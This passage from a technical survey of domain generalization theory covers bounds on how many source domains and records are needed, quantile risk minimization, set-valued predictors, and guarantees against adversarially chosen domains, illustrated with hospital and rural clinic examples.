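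Errors between $\tau-\alpha$ and $\tau$ count as neither success nor failure in this argument. The algorithm doesn't use $\tau$ or $\alpha$, so the same classifier has a series of guarantees for different values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$. A guarantee with a looser error limit and a wider margin covers a larger share of domains.

### Why fewer domains can't be enough

A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on $g$ is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. For each of $g$ shattered domains, Dwork, Hu and Shao construct a second domain with reversed labels, mixed with cases that every classifier in the class gets right. No classifier does well on both domains. With $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.08$, for example, every classifier has an error of at least 0.239 on one of them.

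A coin toss then decides which domain of each pair belongs to the population. Because the class shatters the original domains, some classifier has an error below 0.22 on all the domains that the coin tosses select. But a learner with no data from a pair can only guess which of the two was selected. Suppose the selected domains share a total probability of $4\gamma$, and an easy domain has the rest. A learner then needs at least $g/(16\gamma)$ source domains to keep its error below 0.239 on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. For $g=16$ and $\gamma=0.05$, that is 20.

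The lower bound can fail without the twins, which are added to the original family of domains. If no two domains in a family share any inputs, a learner that knows the family needs no source data to pick a classifier that is best on all of them.

### Flexible classes and similar domains

The domain shattering dimension $g$ can exceed the VC dimension $d$. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that $g$ is at most a constant times $d\log(1/\alpha)$, and that some classes reach this size. For cutoffs and $\tau=0.3$, their construction shatters four domains at $\alpha=0.01$ and seven at $\alpha=0.001$.

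The logarithm comes from counting labelings. Shattering $g$ domains takes $2^g$ classifiers, any two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ on some domain. A sample of order $g/\alpha^2$ points from each domain is enough to tell them all apart, so the classifiers must label the combined $g^2/\alpha^2$ points in $2^g$ different ways. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in at most about $(eN/d)^d$ ways, which limits $g$ to the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$.

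For any class of finite VC dimension, a finite number of random domains is enough to learn a useful classifier, no matter how the domains differ, provided that one classifier in the class does well on essentially all of them. If the best classifier in the class has an error of 0.45, training on more domains will not produce a useful one.

When domains resemble each other, the dimension can be far below $d\log(1/\alpha)$. Suppose every allowed domain lies within $\alpha/2$ of one of $N$ reference domains, where distance is the largest difference in error between two domains over the classifiers whose error is at most $\tau$ on at least one of them. Then $g\le N$, because a shattered set can contain at most one domain per reference. A classifier with an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on one domain has an error below $\tau-\alpha/2$ on the nearby reference, and so below $\tau$ on every other domain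 near that reference.

In the earlier camera example, the error changes by at most 1 point per degree. Every angle from 0 to 90 degrees is within 7.5 degrees of one of six reference angles, spaced 15 degrees apart from 7.5 to 82.5, so $g\le6$ for $\alpha=0.15$. The reference angles appear only in the proof, so nobody needs to know them or place cameras at them.

Like the VC dimension, this dimension is hard to compute in general, so for hospital records we know from the theorem how the number of domains scales but not the actual number. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues use the same dimension to extend their guarantee for adversarially chosen domains to random ones, using less data.

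### Minimizing a quantile of the risk

Dwork, Hu and Shao fix the error limit and bound the share of domains that exceed it. Eastwood and colleagues fix the share and minimize the limit. Their *quantile risk minimization* solves

$$\min_f\ \inf\big\{t:\Pr_{Q\sim M}[R_Q(f)\le t]\ge1-\gamma\big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ this minimizes the median risk, and with $\gamma=0$ essentially the worst case.

The choice of $\gamma$ can change which predictor is best. Suppose one predictor's risk is roughly normal across domains with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.10, and another's has mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.02. The first has the lower median, but at $\gamma=0.05$ the limits are 0.36 and 0.33, and at $\gamma=0.01$ they are 0.43 and 0.35. The second predictor has the lower limit for every $\gamma$ below about 0.11.

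With ten sources, there are only ten risks from which to estimate a quantile, and an estimate taken directly from them cannot exceed the largest. The practical algorithm, EQRM, replaces each source risk with a small bell curve and adds the curves up, so the estimated distribution extends beyond the largest source risk. It extends further if the risks are spread out. The distance also depends on the width of the bell curves, so the choice of width is an assumption about unseen domains. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the algorithm increasingly favours predictors with equal risk on all sources, much as risk extrapolation does.

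Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile is close to a true one for all predictors at once. More records per domain reduce the error in the risk, but reducing the error in the share $\gamma$ requires more domains. For one fixed predictor with exactly known risks, a standard inequality needs about 740 domains to guarantee that the share is accurate to within 0.05 at every level, with 95% confidence. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound needs many domains, but report that EQRM beats earlier methods on Colored MNIST and on datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts.

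### Learning the allowed set from random draws

We can also use random draws to choose the allowed set for worst-case training. Suppose we know the calibration offsets of the lab machines at 19 randomly chosen hospitals. A twentieth hospital drawn the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so its offset is the largest in absolute value with probability 1/20. If we set the limit on the squared offset to the largest value among the 19, the worst-case guarantee from the linear model covers the new hospital with probability 95%, taken over the random choice of all twenty hospitals.

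Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, do this for whole distributions. They represent each source distribution as a point in a space of functions, fit a ball around the points, and use the distributions inside it as the allowed set. A single parameter controls the level of caution. They choose the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over the set, and prove a probabilistic guarantee for an unseen distribution from the same population. In one application, they decide how much of a new coffee product to order, using sales data for similar products.

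### Why more records can't replace more domains

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) gives a lower bound that holds even if every source domain supplies unlimited data. Its construction assigns a biased coin to each of $s$ possible inputs, and each domain labels an input by tossing that input's coin once. The best classifier gives each input the label its coin favours. More records from the same domain only repeat the same tosses.

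For $k$ domains, with $k$ at least the VC dimension and $s$ at most the VC dimension, the excess average error of any learner is in the worst case at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\frac{s-1}{kh},\ \sqrt{\frac{s-1}{k}}\right\},$$

where $h$ is the smallest allowed bias of the coins, from 0 for a fair coin to 1 for one that always lands the same way. With $s=11$, $k=1{,}000$ and $h\le0.1$, this is 0.1 before the constant. Reducing it to 0.01 by adding domains can take up to 100,000 of them, for coins that are close enough to fair.

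The $1/\sqrt k$ rate here doesn't contradict the $1/k$ rate of Dwork, Hu and Shao, because they assume that some classifier does well on every domain. If nearly fair coins decide all the labels, even the best classifier is wrong almost half the time. Wang, Wu and Zhang's bound therefore concerns how fast a learner can approach the best classifier, which may itself have high error.

They attribute the disappointing results on DomainBed to a shortage of domains, since none of its datasets has more than six. As a test, they trained several methods on Colored MNIST with up to 192 training domains, in which colour agreed with the label at different rates:

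| Training domains | Pooling | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

The best classifier based on shape reaches about 75%, so pooling comes close to the maximum. But this test is easier than the usual one, in which the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. Here, the colour-flip rates of the training domains were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so colour predicts nothing in the pooled data when there are many domains. It also predicted nothing in the test domain.

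### Predicting sets of labels

When domains disagree about the right label for an input, a predictor can return several labels. A doctor who receives the set {pneumonia, heart failure} knows less than with a single diagnosis, but the set is more likely to contain the right one. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, measure a set-valued predictor $h$ on a domain $Q$ by its worst miss rate over the labels,

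$$\max_y\Pr_Q[y\notin h(x)\mid y\text{ is the true label}],$$

and count the domain as a success if this is below a chosen limit. They want a predictor that succeeds on as many domains as possible and returns small sets, since the set of all labels never misses.

The dimension of a class of predictors is the largest number of domains on which the class can produce every pattern of success and failure, with no margin between success and failure. This dimension is finite if and only if the class has *uniform convergence*, meaning that the share of source domains on which a predictor succeeds approaches the share in the population for all predictors at once.

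For linear rules, whether the dimension is finite depends on the number of input variables. With one variable, each label has a cutoff, and moving the cutoff in one direction never lowers that label's miss rate, so the dimension is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more variables and no restriction on the domains, the dimension is infinite, so no number of source domains gives uniform convergence.

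Ordinary learning theory doesn't have this problem with linear rules, because a data point has a fixed number of coordinates while an unrestricted domain has infinitely many degrees of freedom. But the result doesn't prove that every learner fails. Dwork, Hu and Shao obtain a finite dimension for ordinary classification error by ignoring domains whose error falls inside the margin. Their bound of $d\log(1/\alpha)$ also grows without limit as the margin $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

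Tsibulsky and colleagues restore the guarantee by restricting the shape of the domains. They assume that the inputs for each label $y$ are normal with any mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\sigma\Sigma_y$, where only the scale $\sigma$ and the mean may differ between domains. A linear rule that includes the label $y$ when $w^\top x\ge b$ then keeps its miss rate below the limit exactly when

$$w^\top\mu-b>z\sqrt{\sigma}\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_yw},$$

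where $z$ depends only on the limit. This condition is linear in $\mu$ and $\sqrt\sigma$. Each domain therefore acts like an ordinary data point with one more coordinate than the inputs have, and the standard theory applies.

With $|Y|$ labels and $d$ input variables, a number of domains of order

$$\frac{|Y|^2\big(d+\log(|Y|/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. With probability above $1-\delta$, every linear predictor that succeeds on all sources then fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the population. For two labels, ten variables, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 5,500 domains, times a constant. The guarantee covers the miss rate but not the size of the sets, which could still be too large to be useful.

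### Rare domains and biased draws

Under any of these guarantees, a rare domain can still have any error. If the average error is 0.01, a domain with a probability of 1% or less can have an error of 1. A guarantee for all but 5% of domains allows an error of 1 on a domain with a probability of up to 5%. If a domain is rare enough, the sources are unlikely to include it. For example, a domain with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 100 random draws about 90% of the time.

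Domains that are common in reality can be rare among the sources, because hospitals that share data are seldom a random sample of all hospitals. Suppose rural clinics make up 30% of hospitals but only 3% of the population from which the sources are drawn. A classifier that fails at every rural clinic can then satisfy a guarantee for 95% of that population while failing at 30% of real hospitals. In general, if no kind of hospital is more than $c$ times as common in reality as in the sampled population, a failure rate of $\gamma$ in that population can be as high as $c\gamma$ in reality. Using this bound requires knowing $c$, which is infinite if some kind of hospital never shares data.

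## Domains chosen by an adversary

There is little reason to regard a rural clinic as a random draw from the hospitals that share data. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues therefore assume no link between the sources and the new domain, and an adversary may choose all of them. As the child's record showed, no classifier can then guarantee an error below 1/2, so they instead require the learner to do about as well on the new domain as the worst classifier that still fits the sources.

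Deng and colleagues first asked whether data from research hospitals could yield a predictor that also works for remote populations. Their guarantee requires every rare domain to resemble a common one. The question has since become more pressing. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that a $50 billion federal programme is about to bring many AI health tools to rural America, with little evidence on whether they improve care there.

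### The benchmark set

Let $H$ be a class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, and let $P_1,\dots,P_k$ be the sources. The one assumption is that some classifier $f^*$ in $H$ has an error of at most $\alpha$ on every source. It may do badly on the new domain. For a limit $\beta>\alpha$, the *benchmark set* contains every classifier that does reasonably well on all the sources:

$$H_\beta=\{f\in H:\ R_{P_i}(f)\le\beta\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

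The paper calls the task *adversarial domain generalization*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's classifier $\hat f$ must satisfy

$$R_Q(\hat f)\le\max_{f\in H_\beta}R_Q(f)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every domain } Q.$$

Any member of the benchmark set meets this requirement, even with $\varepsilon=0$. The slack $\varepsilon$ helps only a learner whose classifier lies outside the set.

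For example, let $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, and suppose the class contains three rules for diagnosing a disease. Hospital A tests its sickest patients on one brand of lab machine, so the brand predicts the disease there.

| Rule | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Error at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab value above 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Lab value above 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
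| Brand of machine | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With data from both hospitals, only the two lab-value rules remain, and the error at the clinic is guaranteed to be at most $0.12+\varepsilon$. If the sources are hospital A and 49 hospitals identical to it, all three rules remain, and the guarantee weakens to $0.5+\varepsilon$, which is no better than random guessing. Training on the pooled data would pick the brand rule, because it has the lowest error on those sources.

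We can split the guarantee into two parts by the same step as in the bound based on $H$-divergence:

$$R_Q(\hat f)\le R_Q(f^*)+\max_{f\in H_\beta}Q[f(x)\ne f^*(x)]+\varepsilon.$$

If all the survivors agree about the clinic's patients, the middle term is zero and the learner does about as well as $f^*$. But they can all agree and be wrong, and then $R_Q(f^*)$ is high and the guarantee allows a high error.

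### How many records the learner needs

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of source records that the task requires in the worst case is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The fraction $\beta/(\beta-\alpha)^2$ is roughly the number of records needed to distinguish an error of $\alpha$ from an error of $\beta$. Among $n$ records, the expected numbers of mistakes differ by $(\beta-\alpha)n$, while each count varies by about $\sqrt{\beta n}$ by chance. The difference exceeds this variation once $n$ is larger than the fraction, which is 40 for $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$. With 50 source hospitals and $d=100$, the leading term is 200,000 records, or 4,000 per hospital, ignoring constants and logarithms.

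Lowering $\beta$ removes more classifiers from the benchmark set, which can tighten the guarantee, but it also increases the leading term, which is 3 million at $\beta=0.06$.

The *relaxed benchmark* also admits classifiers whose error exceeds $\beta$ on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the sources. For $\gamma$ between $1/k$ and $1/4$, the factor $k$ becomes $1/\gamma$:

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac1\gamma\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

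With $\gamma=0.1$, the leading term is 40,000 records, a fifth of the number for the strict benchmark. With 500 sources, it stays at 40,000, while the number for the strict benchmark rises to 2 million.

To meet the strict benchmark, the learner measures every classifier's error at every hospital and returns one that stays below 0.075, halfway between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at all of them. For the relaxed benchmark, it can test groups of hospitals instead. With 50 hospitals and $\gamma=0.1$, the relaxed benchmark allows failure at up to five. A classifier that misses this benchmark fails at six or more, so its average error over some group of six exceeds 0.1, while the average error of $f^*$ is at most 0.05 over every group. The learner needs about 4,000 records from each group of six, or about 670 per hospital. The roughly 16 million such groups share records, and the number of tests adds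 only a logarithmic term to the number of records needed.

That logarithm grows with the number of hospitals, so Dwork and colleagues give a second method for large $k$. It repeatedly picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of records from it, and marks every classifier whose error on the batch exceeds the halfway point. With 50 hospitals and $\gamma=0.1$, $f^*$ gets a mark in at most 0.4% of batches, while a classifier outside the relaxed benchmark gets one in at least 10%. The learner returns the classifier with the fewest marks. If there are many hospitals, most don't have to supply any data.

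Both methods compare all the classifiers in the class. The bounds cover the number of records but not the computing time, which could be prohibitive for a class as large as all neural networks of a given design.

### A good classifier hidden among near-copies

The lower bound for the strict benchmark comes from a family of problems in which one classifier is slightly better than a vast number of others, but each source shows this for only some of them. Every input is a string of bits, and each classifier outputs one particular bit as the label. One special bit has an error of $\alpha$ on every source. The rest form $k$ blocks of $M$ bits each. A bit in block $i$ has an error slightly above $\beta$ on source $i$ and an error of $\alpha$ on all other sources. In the new domain, the bits are random and the special bit is always the correct label.

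With two sources, two bits per block, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the errors are:

| Classifier | Source 1 | Source 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special bit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Either bit in block 1 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Either bit in block 2 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The learner doesn't know which bit is special. Only that bit still predicts the label in the new domain, where the guarantee requires an error of at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon<1/4$, a classifier that meets this requirement agrees with the special bit more often than with any other, so a successful learner has in effect identified it.

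Suppose the learner already knows the contents of every block except block 1. It still has to find the special bit among $M+1$ candidates. Only records from source 1 help, because all the candidates have the same error on every other source. Finding one coordinate with mean $\alpha$ among $M$ coordinates with mean just above $\beta$ takes on the order of $\beta\log M/(\beta-\alpha)^2$ records. The same holds for every other source, so the total is $k$ times as large. A class of VC dimension at most $d$ can contain about $2^d$ such classifiers, so $\log M$ can be proportional to $d$. The bound holds even if the learner chooses where to sample next based on what it has already seen.

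The bound holds for the worst class of a given VC dimension, and this class is highly artificial. For $d=100$, the strings have about $10^{30}$ bits. A practical class for diagnosis might need far fewer records.

To carry the argument over to the relaxed benchmark, Dwork and colleagues repeat sources. Take a hard problem with eight sources and copy each at least six times to make 50. A classifier that fails on one original source now fails on at least six of the 50, one more than the benchmark forgives. The relaxed benchmark for the 50 sources is therefore the same as the strict benchmark for the eight. A learner that solves the relaxed problem also solves the strict one with the same number of records, so it needs at least $8\times4{,}000=32{,}000$, again before constants. (The exact factor is 8 here, and $1/\gamma=10$ is an approximation.)

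### Why doing well on the sources is cheaper

A learner that only has to do well on the sources needs much less data. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) look for a predictor whose largest source error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their algorithm chooses which source to sample next as it goes, and needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ records. With $d=100$ and $k=50$, $d+k$ is 150, while $dk$ is 5,000.

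Their predictor picks a classifier at random from a list for each prediction, which can hide the failures of individual classifiers. Suppose each of 50 classifiers has an error of 30% on a different source and 5% on the other 49. A random choice among them has an error of 5.5% on every source. Yet the strict benchmark with $\beta=0.1$ excludes all 50, and in the new domain each could be wrong half the time while $f^*$ makes no mistakes. If the learner must output a single classifier from the class, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed rises to about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

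The cheaper rate carries over to the strict benchmark if the class contains the majority vote of any collection of its members and $\beta>2\alpha$. A majority vote is wrong only when at least half of the voters are, so its error is at most twice their average error. The number of records is then about

$$\frac{d+k+\log(1/\delta)}{(\beta-2\alpha)^2}.$$

For $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.1$, $d=100$ and $k=50$, the leading term is about 23,000, compared with 62,000 from the general formula. Few classes meet the condition. Cutoffs on a single lab value are one example, because a majority vote of several cutoffs is the median cutoff. Intervals fail because a vote among the intervals from 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 0 to 3 gives two separate intervals instead of one.

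### A few labelled records from the clinic

Suppose the clinic sends $m$ labelled records of its own before training. One might expect this to reduce the need for source data. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case it doesn't, beyond a constant factor, until $m$ reaches the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With that many records, the learner can train on the clinic's data without using the sources. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading term is 10,000 records. If every member of the benchmark set makes no errors at the clinic, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ and the leading term falls to 1,000.

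The proof adds noise to the labels in the hidden-bit problem. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the special bit matches the clinic's label 70% of the time and every other bit matches it half the time. Each clinic record carries on the order of $\varepsilon^2$ information about the special bit, and the learner needs on the order of $\log M$ for each block. If the clinic's records supply a tenth of that, each source must still supply most of the rest.

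The theorem concerns what it takes to match the worst survivor, so a small local sample can still help lower the error. In the example with 50 copies of hospital A, a few dozen labelled records from the clinic would probably show that the lab-value rules beat the brand rule. The guarantee doesn't reflect this improvement, because the brand rule already satisfies it.

### The saving when domains are random

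The relaxed benchmark also reduces the number of records needed when the sources and the new domain are drawn at random from one population. The min-max method that Dwork, Hu and Shao analysed estimates every classifier's error on every source domain, so the number of records grows in proportion to $k$. With the relaxed benchmark and a fixed $\gamma$, the number of records doesn't depend on $k$.

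Let $g$ be the domain shattering dimension for an error limit of $\beta+\eta$ and a margin of $\eta/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sources, every classifier in the relaxed benchmark has an error above $\beta+\eta$ on at most a share

$$\gamma+C\big(\sqrt{\gamma a}+a\big),\qquad a=\frac{g\log^2(2k)+\log(2/\delta)}{k},$$

of the population, where $C$ is a constant. The first term is the price of the relaxation. A learner that forgives failure on 10% of the sources can't use this bound to promise failure on fewer than 10% of new domains. To get down to about 1%, $\gamma$ has to be about 0.01, which raises the leading term from 40,000 records to 400,000.

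The number of domains still has to be large. With $g=3$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $C=1$, the bound on the share of bad domains is 0.41 for 1,000 domains and 0.13 for 100,000. The saving in records is measured against one analysis of min-max training, and another method might need as few records without the relaxation.

The bound applies to each classifier separately. Each survivor may fail on only 10% of domains, but they can fail on different ones, so nearly every new domain may have at least one survivor that fails on it. The adversarial guarantee, which uses the worst survivor on each domain, would then be weak on almost every domain, even though the classifier the learner returned is probably fine at any given clinic.

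### Regret instead of error

The main objection is that the guarantee limits *regret*, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of some comparator, but not the error itself. A clinic that adopts the classifier learns only that another classifier that did well at the research hospitals would not have done much better on the clinic's patients. To bound its error rate, the clinic would need to know how well those classifiers perform on its own patients.

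Dwork and colleagues reply that no absolute guarantee is possible without assumptions about the new domain, so the learner can only be asked to do as well as the sources allow. If the sources are informative, every survivor does well and the bound is low. Otherwise the bound is high, as Dwork and colleagues think it should be. They compare this with ordinary learning theory, where a guarantee is often relative to the best classifier in the class. That comparison makes their guarantee look stronger than it is, because it is relative to the worst survivor rather than the best.

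An advantage of this approach is that its one assumption is testable with source data. If no classifier in the class does well at all 50 hospitals, enough records will show it. Nobody can test limits on distance, density ratios or shifts this way, because they concern a domain that has supplied no data.

However, this approach replaces much of what others assume about domains with assumptions about $H$. If the class is flexible enough, for every survivor it contains another classifier that gives the same labels to all source patients and the opposite labels to everyone else. The guarantee is then useless for any clinic whose patients don't resemble those in the sources. A narrower class allows less of this disagreement, but may contain no classifier that works at the clinic.

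The relaxed benchmark can also allow a bad rule that only one source exposes. In the table of diagnostic rules, only hospital B exposed the brand rule. If it is one of ten hospitals and the other nine are like hospital A, then $\gamma=0.1$ allows the brand rule again, and the guarantee at the clinic rises from 0.12 to 0.5. Dwork and colleagues defend the relaxation as optimism, suited to cases where a few sources may be anomalous. That is reasonable if the odd hospital has bad data, but not if it is the only one that resembles the clinic.

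Competing with the worst survivor can also be too modest a goal if we trust that one of the survivors is right at the clinic. Without that assumption, no deterministic classifier can beat the worst survivor on every possible domain, because the adversary can always pick a patient the classifier gets wrong. With it, suppose there are three survivors and three equally common kinds of patient, and each survivor labels a different kind as ill and the other two as healthy. If one survivor is right, each of the others is wrong about two thirds of the patients, so the guarantee allows an error of 2/3. Labelling everyone healthy has an error of 1/3, whichever survivor is right.
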